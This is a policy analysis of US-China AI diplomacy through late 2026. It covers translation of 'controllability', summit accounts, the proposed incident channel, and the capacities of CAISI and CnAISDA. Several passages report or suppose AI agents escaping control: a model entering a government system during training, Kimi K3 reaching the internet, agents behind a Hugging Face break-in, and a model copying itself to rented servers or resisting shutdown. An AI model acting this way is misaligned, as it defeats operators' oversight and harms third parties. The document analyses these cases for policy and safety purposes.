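In arguments about foreign technology, the word concerns dependence on a supplier. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) describes Xi Jinping's position that China should adopt only foreign technology that is "controllable". An imported server could work exactly as instructed and still fail this test, because its maker might withhold updates or hide a backdoor in it. To stress independence, writers can use *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "self-reliant and controllable".

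The official pair *anquan kekong* (安全可控) combines the two ambiguous words. Translators can render it as "safe and controllable", which suggests a well-behaved machine, or "secure and controllable", which suggests a trusted supplier. After the September 2026 summit, the China Economic Net commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) proposed "systems that are *anquan kekong*" (系统安全可控) as a topic for the new talks with Washington. It also says that AI must remain under human control (受控于人), so it probably uses the phrase in the first sense. The meaning is less clear in a 2025 speech by Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, who called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI (China Daily, 2025).

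British politicians use nearly the same English phrase with a narrower meaning. The House of Lords Library cites a parliamentary question about keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". The question followed a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous systems might evade human oversight. A reader used to this meaning could easily miss the issue of foreign suppliers in a Chinese text.

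The US government has both concerns too. Trump's June memorandum on national security AI addresses each, but does not use a single word for both.

### Two versions of the September announcement

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of what the two sides had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts in English. The table adds the Chinese terms that China Economic Net used.

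| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (中美人工智能对话) |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" (人工智能相关风险和惠益) |
| Purpose of the new channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" (人工智能事件) |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, not a translation error. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders agreed to use the new name. Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses it. Chinese has an equivalent, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). *The U.S. and China Plan to Establish a Communication Channel* (Easy Mandarin News, 2026), an article for language learners,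 uses that phrase for Trump's remarks but calls the talks an AI dialogue.

The White House almost certainly used "SI" to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Under that definition, none of the break-ins of 2026 would count as an "SI incident", and neither country would have had anything to report. A later administration could drop Trump's vocabulary and still inherit the document, and its lawyers would have to work out what "SI" had meant.

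"Incident" may cause more trouble. Stan notes that the White House did not say what would count as one. The Chinese word, *shijian* (事件), is no more precise, since it can refer to almost any notable event.

### What the institutes call themselves

China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, but its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which DigiChina translates as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

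CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety, as official Chinese usually does. Vice-minister Li, for example, said that "development and security" must advance together, with *anquan* officially translated as "security". CnAISDA's English name puts safety first, presumably because its founders wanted foreign safety institutes to recognise it as a counterpart. Because the Chinese order is conventional, it is weak evidence of the members' real priorities.

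"Research network" is a more informative description of CnAISDA than "association", which suggests a more unified body. DigiChina found that CnAISDA launched in February 2025 as a consortium of eight existing institutions with no announced director. CnAISDA's English website also described it as representing China in work with "AI security research institutions", although the organisation's own name contains the word "safety".

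Britain and the United States both announced AI Safety Institutes in November 2023 and have since renamed them. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British change is almost invisible in Chinese, because *anquan* is the normal translation of both "safety" and "security". The American change is obvious, since "standards" and "innovation" have their own Chinese words and *anquan* no longer appears in the name.

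These names are a poor guide to what each institute tests. UK AISI published its replication test after replacing "safety" with "security" in its name, and it still studies whether models act as their developers intend.

### How a joint test could go wrong

Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one agree to measure the "controllability" (可控性) of the same open-weight model and exchange scores. The American institute starts from the Brookings glossary, which defines controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" a system's decisions and output. It interrupts the model with a new instruction in each of 100 tasks, and the model complies in 70.

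The Chinese team starts from TC260's second framework, which recommends guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs to "ensure the controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". The team therefore sends the model 100 forbidden requests, and the filter blocks 98. The Chinese institute reports 98%, while the other institute reports 70%. Both figures are accurate, but each institute may suspect the other of cheating. A team that understood controllability as independence from foreign suppliers might not run the model at all.

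Matching scores would be worse because nobody would have a reason to look for the mistake. If both institutes reported 98%, officials would probably treat the results as independent confirmation of each other, even though each institute had measured a different property.

Agreeing on an English definition would not be enough either. The Brookings glossary puts the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system under another term, "governability", so an American team could follow the definition of controllability and never test whether the model can be switched off. It would be safer to agree on an observable result, such as the number of runs in which the model keeps working after its operator orders it to stop. That is easy to translate, and the two sides would not need to agree on a term for it.

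### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Early on, the participants found that they needed shared definitions to understand each other's positions precisely, according to a Brookings event transcript (2025).

American and Chinese experts decided to write parallel glossaries, one by each side. The first pair came out in August 2024 and dealt largely with military matters; Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) begins by defining "weapon". At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both sides published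 their entries on loss of control on the same day in January 2026.

The glossaries let each side see what the other means, but they did not produce a common definition of loss of control. They are also not binding. Brookings states that its definitions are unofficial and that government policy would supersede them.

Some of the remaining differences may be deliberate. A 2025 article from Tsinghua CISS argues that countries favour terms that suit their interests. On this view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" puts Silicon Valley at the centre, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" supports its call for a wider distribution of power. A glossary can document these choices, but it cannot stop either government from using a term it finds useful.

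Xiao Qian, who edited the Chinese entry on loss of control, still considers work on terminology worthwhile. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that she listed it among a few realistic topics for the two countries, along with technical exchanges on safety evaluation.

Even that entry's English and Chinese versions differ on testing. The English, citing TC260's second framework, says developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for loss-of-control risk. The Chinese (开发者定期进行测试) says that developers regularly conduct tests and has no word for "required". An American official who read only the English could conclude that Chinese companies are legally required to run these tests, although the framework is voluntary.

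## What have the two governments agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They have not agreed to test any model together or to accept each other's test results. Bessent has said he expects the two governments to exchange testing methods, but China's official summaries do not mention such an exchange.

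### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Officials from the two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. Each side published its own summary, and neither announced any work on testing or loss of control. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

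Biden and Xi affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The statement does not cover an AI model that acts without anyone's permission, and it requires no testing.

The current talks date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention tests or loss of control.

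Bessent had been more specific during the visit. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the two countries planned a protocol of best practices to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. The protocol was about misuse, so a test for loss of control would be of little help, because a model that never resists its operators can still be dangerous if a criminal is operating it.

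### The September talks

He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. The meeting was mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end, reporting that the two teams discussed it but giving no details. According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry later called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry was apparently not counting Geneva. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent used the meeting to press for the incident channel.

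Xi arrived in Washington three days later. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's summary of the talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries should ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". This was the closest either leader came to discussing loss of control in public that week. Xi did not propose a way to check whether a model was under control.

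The White House published the results late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts, which make the same three commitments: a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for incidents. None mentions testing or loss of control. The commitments are also easy to fulfil, because two delegations could "exchange views" by reading prepared statements to each other, and the governments set no date for opening the channel.

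CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, which could matter if an AI agent attacked a military network and the victim assumed a person had ordered it.

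### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel, or what either side would have to do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that all three questions were still open two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

American descriptions of a reportable incident have changed. In New York, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The September text refers only to "incidents". In November, he described a channel for each country to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

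These definitions would lead to different outcomes in real cases. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident involved an American model and may have been serious, but it had no obvious effect on Chinese or American security. Washington might have had to tell Beijing about it under Bessent's November wording, but probably not under his September proposal.

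Open-weight models make it unclear which government should report an incident. An American start-up was running Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model got onto the internet during a test in August. K3 is Chinese, so on a literal reading of the November wording Beijing should have alerted Washington, although the Americans knew first. Bessent has also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. China could hardly report attacks by unknown people running copies of a model on computers it cannot monitor.

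Staffing would affect how useful an alert is. A diplomat could report that an agent had escaped, but an engineer at the other end would want to know which servers it was using and how to recognise its traffic. Somebody would also have to be on duty at all hours, because a copy of a model can start running on a new machine in minutes.

The people on duty could only pass on what they knew. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until a week after the attack ended, so the alert would have come a week late even if OpenAI had then called Washington at once and Washington had called Beijing within the hour.

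The two governments may find it hardest to agree on what each must do after an alert. Suppose Beijing reports that a Chinese company's agent has copied itself to rented servers in Virginia. American officials would have to decide whether to shut the servers down immediately or preserve them as evidence, and whether to let Chinese engineers see the logs. They might also suspect that the agent was a spying operation and the alert a cover story. Even if both governments are honest, one could misread the other. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a country could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two sides lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

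Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency. Regular contact would give officials a chance to work through cases like these. It would also help them interpret a year without an alert, which could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that a government preferred not to admit a failure to its rival.

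### Bessent's expectation about testing

Bessent made his remark about exchanging testing practices on 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, in a speech at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dinner in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released.

Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that the United States expected to exchange testing practices, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on his speech. The agreement to establish the channel appears in both governments' September texts. EconoTimes describes the testing exchange as part of the US side's expected agenda, and China's public summary did not list it.

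Bessent also expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This is closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the September commitments. The phrase could equally mean stopping a model from evading its operators or requiring a person to approve every loan or air strike. Only the first would need tests like those run by UK AISI or the Shanghai laboratory.

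It is also unclear how mutual the exchange would be. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". If he still holds that view, he may expect China mainly to adopt American methods. Chinese officials would probably resist, and they have methods of their own to offer.

Chinese coverage of the speech varied. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported that Bessent had described a new dialogue to guard against shared risks, but did not mention testing or the alert channel. The Chinese-language outlet Phoenix included both in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (凤凰网, 2026), reporting that Bessent hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange standards for testing large models (交流大模型测试规范).

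Xinhua's omission is therefore weak evidence that Beijing opposes the idea. Shi and Liu were covering an evening of speeches in a short article, and Chinese readers could find the proposal elsewhere. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation on science and technology in general. In Phoenix's account, he neither accepted nor rejected an exchange on testing.

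### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American limits on AI chips. The main accounts differ on what the two leaders said about AI and on who agreed to it.

| Account | What it contains about AI | Whose position |
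|---|---|---|
| Xinhua in English | The two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi's |
| Xinhua in Chinese | The same, plus a call for more cooperation in areas including farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能) | Xi's and Trump's separately |
| Trump | The two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Both leaders' |
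| Bessent | Humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Both leaders' |

Xinhua's English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits Trump's remarks on AI. Its Chinese account includes some, and uses his own term for the technology, which China had avoided in its September announcement. Neither account reports that the leaders agreed on AI, only what each said, and the claims of agreement come from the American side.

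"Guardrails" could cover almost anything. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a slightly different phrase and adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. If the leaders had approved a written list of guardrails, one of the governments would probably have published it. Trump has objected to regulation, so he may not have had binding rules in mind.

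Bessent's account is more definite, but he was inconsistent about how far the agreement went. In the CNBC interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small border clash would violate the first version but perhaps not the others.

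Neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also has a weaker public record than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written summary of the Lima meeting. Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in a television interview, and Xinhua's two accounts do not mention military AI.

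None of the four accounts mentions testing models before release or reports progress on the incident channel. The leaders may have discussed both in private. But Bessent had said in New York that Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, and when he later listed the trip's major achievements, he named the military agreement.

### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the governments held the exchange they had promised for November. They had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November. Neither Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview describes a session of the AI dialogue or any results from one.

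The promised exchange of views may have been the leaders' own meeting. Phoenix had reported that the United States would consult China on "super intelligence" during the Shenzhen summit, and the two presidents did discuss AI. On a generous reading, that fulfils the promise, but they would have had little time for the details of testing because they also covered trade, Taiwan, energy and narcotics in the same hour. Officials could also have met separately without publicising it.

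An AI dialogue without a public agenda could easily take longer to start than the new Board of Trade, which took six months. The leaders created the board at their May summit, and China's commerce ministry says it first met, by video, on 13 November. Trade already had established negotiators and a specific target of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

Trade could also disrupt the AI talks. The same senior officials are handling both, and the two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might prefer to start with something easy. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier.

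Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The plan could include the AI dialogue, but Xinhua did not report whether it will.

### From an alert to an assessment

An incident alert would give each country much less than a shared assessment would. An assessment is meant to find the danger before something goes wrong, and an alert comes afterward. The country sending the alert decides what to include, and it does not have to show how it knows or to have tested the model. An alert would not even require the exchange of methods that Bessent expects, which is the least demanding form of shared assessment.

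The alert is easier to agree to for the same reasons, since neither side has to reveal the abilities of a model that is behaving normally or give foreign testers access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a different order to the UN Security Council that September. Roytburg reports that he wanted countries to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts and have no public plan for verification.

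That makes the first serious alert harder to believe. Suppose Washington warns that an American model has escaped and can break into most company networks. Chinese officials would want to know how the Americans measured this, whether the model resists being shut down, and whether the figures describe one agent or a thousand working together. If the two countries had already compared their tests, American officials might be able to answer with a few numbers. Otherwise, the Chinese would have to trust the warning or investigate it themselves while the model was still loose.

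Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could get in the way. The two governments could start with incidents that are already public, so that neither would have to disclose a secret. For the Hugging Face break-in, each could write the alert it would have wanted to receive and list the test results it would have needed to judge the danger. Comparing the lists would show which tests both governments consider worth running.

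## Are the two safety institutes suitable counterparts?

The two institutes are only partly suitable counterparts. CAISI can test frontier models, including some that American companies have not released. But it is small, it has no permanent director, and its duties include assessing Chinese AI as an adversary's technology. CnAISDA exists mainly to talk to foreign institutes. It does not test models itself and has no known power over Chinese developers.

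| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A unit of the US Commerce Department | A network of existing Chinese institutions |
| Whom it answers to | The Commerce Department formally, and the White House informally | Unclear, though it has some government backing |
| Staff and money | $10 million a year | No dedicated staff or separate budget in 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five American developers | None known |
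| Ability to run tests | Has its own testers and private benchmarks | Relies on its members |
| Authority to deal with foreigners | Has tested models with Britain, but has no public mandate to work with China | Describes itself as representing China, but cannot clearly commit the government |

### CAISI's mission and its access to models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that the institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre.

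Lutnick wanted CAISI's evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He also told CAISI to investigate malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. He did not list loss of control, and in mid-2025 most of the evidence for that risk came from experiments. After the break-ins of 2026, CAISI could reasonably argue that loss of control is a demonstrable risk too.

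Because Lutnick made these changes by announcement, a later secretary could presumably undo them the same way. A Chinese partner would therefore want a more senior official to approve any joint project.

CAISI's main strength is its access to American models. The Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. They let CAISI test models before release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing versions with fewer safeguards makes it easier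 to elicit a model's capabilities.

However, these companies agreed to national security testing by their own government. CAISI would presumably need their consent before showing a Chinese tester an unreleased model, or even its detailed scores. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) also reported in September that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models the month before but had not published it. Without seeing the framework, a Chinese institute could not tell whether its own procedures were compatible with it.

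### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Its first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

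The differences in security were larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

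That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 and behind the leading American models.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is the most useful for considering mutual recognition, because CAISI and the developer reached different conclusions about the same model. DeepSeek's figures put V4 level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that V4 did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and worse on several others, including two whose questions are not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst.

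CAISI combines results from different benchmarks using a statistical method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two. When the scores are equal, the model should succeed half the time. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to confirm it had set the model up correctly. Mutual recognition would need checks like this because a badly configured model can look safer than it is.

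Some of CAISI's findings on Chinese models have been positive. It reported in 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST adds that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

CAISI worked with UK AISI to test Kimi K3 in July 2026. They had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes note that the network had no active defenders. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to some of their hacking tests.

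None of these evaluations reports a test of replication or resistance to shutdown. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, has published tests of self-replication and strategic deception, so the Chinese side has published more on this subject.

### Can CAISI assess an adversary and work with it?

Lutnick described the first DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese officials would have good reason to expect him to use a joint test in the same way.

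CAISI also scores Chinese models on how far their answers agree with Communist Party talking points. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), reports that Chinese institutions have political tests of their own, including tests for outputs that the government thinks would harm the country's image. The two sides would have to leave all these political tests out of a joint evaluation.

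Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) is another source of friction. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He is also one of two White House officials whom Lutnick invited to help manage CAISI. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear that data from a safety test would be used as evidence in a case about copying.

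These conflicts don't rule out a partnership. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, and would do so whether or not the countries cooperated. Its staff already know how to run those models and where the developers' own figures can be misleading, which would help in a joint project. The greater danger is that CAISI would use something it learned from Chinese colleagues in its next report on an adversary. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on who could see the results and what either side could publish.

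### CAISI in late 2026

The administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. It is not an obvious choice to exchange findings with China when it no longer shares them with the American public.

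By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the evaluations of Chinese models all appeared under its previous name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

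ABC News reports that some critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Being closer to the president would help CAISI get permission to work with China, but it would also make it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss an unwelcome result as political.

### What CnAISDA can do

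CnAISDA's eight founding members are mostly research institutions. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists them:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
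- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The last two belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CCID has done little international work on AI policy, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

During 2024, several Chinese groups appeared to be competing to become the national safety institute. Singer and colleagues think that setting up CnAISDA as a network let the government avoid choosing among them. The network also gave CnAISDA well-connected leaders, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public advocate.

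Fu said that CnAISDA had government support but did not explain what this involved. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by the same authors as the Carnegie study, reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, later confirmed the backing in public. The article still describes CnAISDA's relationship with the government as ambiguous. CnAISDA had no Chinese-language website, which suggests that it was addressing foreigners. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

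CnAISDA's public activities have mainly been meetings and statements. At its launch in Paris in February 2025, it called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. That July it hosted panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Chinese companies renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its name. DeepSeek had signed the original commitments but did not join the renewal. If CnAISDA could not get one of China's leading developers to renew a voluntary pledge, it would probably struggle to get access to that developer's unreleased models.

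It returned to the conference in July 2026 with a closed-door meeting of more than 70 people on evaluation, standards and cooperation. Yao named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main categories of risk, along with misuse and cognitive erosion. He argued that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust, and participants discussed mutual recognition of standards. These are the right subjects for a shared assessment, but the Tsinghua institute did not mention any decision or planned test in its account of the meeting.

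The Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI, all members of CnAISDA, have evaluated models for safety, though Singer and colleagues found the nature and quality of some of this work unclear. CnAISDA could therefore introduce American testers to capable Chinese ones. But it has no known power to order a member to take part or to make a company hand over a model.

### Outside the international network

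Ten governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute was its first chair. China was not a founding member, although it had signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety.

One reason China was not a founding member of the network is that it had no national institute to send until CnAISDA launched three months later. DigiChina interprets the launch partly as an attempt to get China included in international discussions. But in its 2026 description of CnAISDA, the Tsinghua institute does not call it a member of the network. The founding members were all American allies or close partners, which probably made it easier for them to share sensitive methods, and admitting a rival could make them more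 guarded.

The United States had committed $11 million to the network, but $3.8 million of this was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled.

In July 2026, China launched an alternative to the safety network, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names eight of them, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, and none of the eight helped found the network. If the two groups drift further apart, each may develop its own testing standards.

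Some members of the network have worked with Chinese institutions anyway. Singapore collaborated with BAAI on adversarial testing, and UK AISI has approached Chinese organisations. Either country could help an American and a Chinese institute compare methods before the two institutes are willing to meet directly.

### No documented contact

CAISI and CnAISDA have no publicly recorded direct contact, agreement or joint test. The closest they are known to have come is the Shanghai meeting of July 2026, which included members of an American delegation to the conference. The organisers did not name the Americans or say that anyone from CAISI attended. Staff may have met privately or at international events, but neither institute has announced any such meeting.

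American export controls would complicate a meeting. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to listed organisations. According to AI Frontiers, the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. If CAISI explained an elicitation method with BAAI staff present, lawyers might have to decide whether it had transferred technology. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its employees would have particular reason to be careful.

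### Who else could do the work?

Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks so far, and neither the Treasury nor a vice-premier's office is equipped to test AI models. CAISI answers to other parts of the US government, and CnAISDA has no known link to He. A different vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, led China's delegation to the Paris summit where CnAISDA launched, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Bessent and He would therefore have to appoint testers and get the agreement of whoever supervises them.

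On the American side, the White House could take over the work. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton has the authority to coordinate agencies, but Beijing would be wary of opening its models to the head of American intelligence. It would also be wary of opening them to the National Security Agency, which oversees the classified hacking test.

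A national laboratory under the Department of Energy might suit technical work better. These laboratories have long experience protecting weapons secrets, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put AI testing in that department. Congress has not passed the bill, so a laboratory would need new instructions and money. A non-profit such as METR could start sooner and has already investigated incidents inside American companies, but it could not speak for the government.

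China's Ministry of State Security would be a poor choice for similar reasons, since its staff would have a professional interest in anything American testers revealed about their methods. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a stronger candidate. It regulates AI companies and oversees the framework that describes loss of control, so it could put more pressure on a developer to cooperate than CnAISDA could. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology could work through CAICT, which tests models and helped organise the companies' safety commitments.

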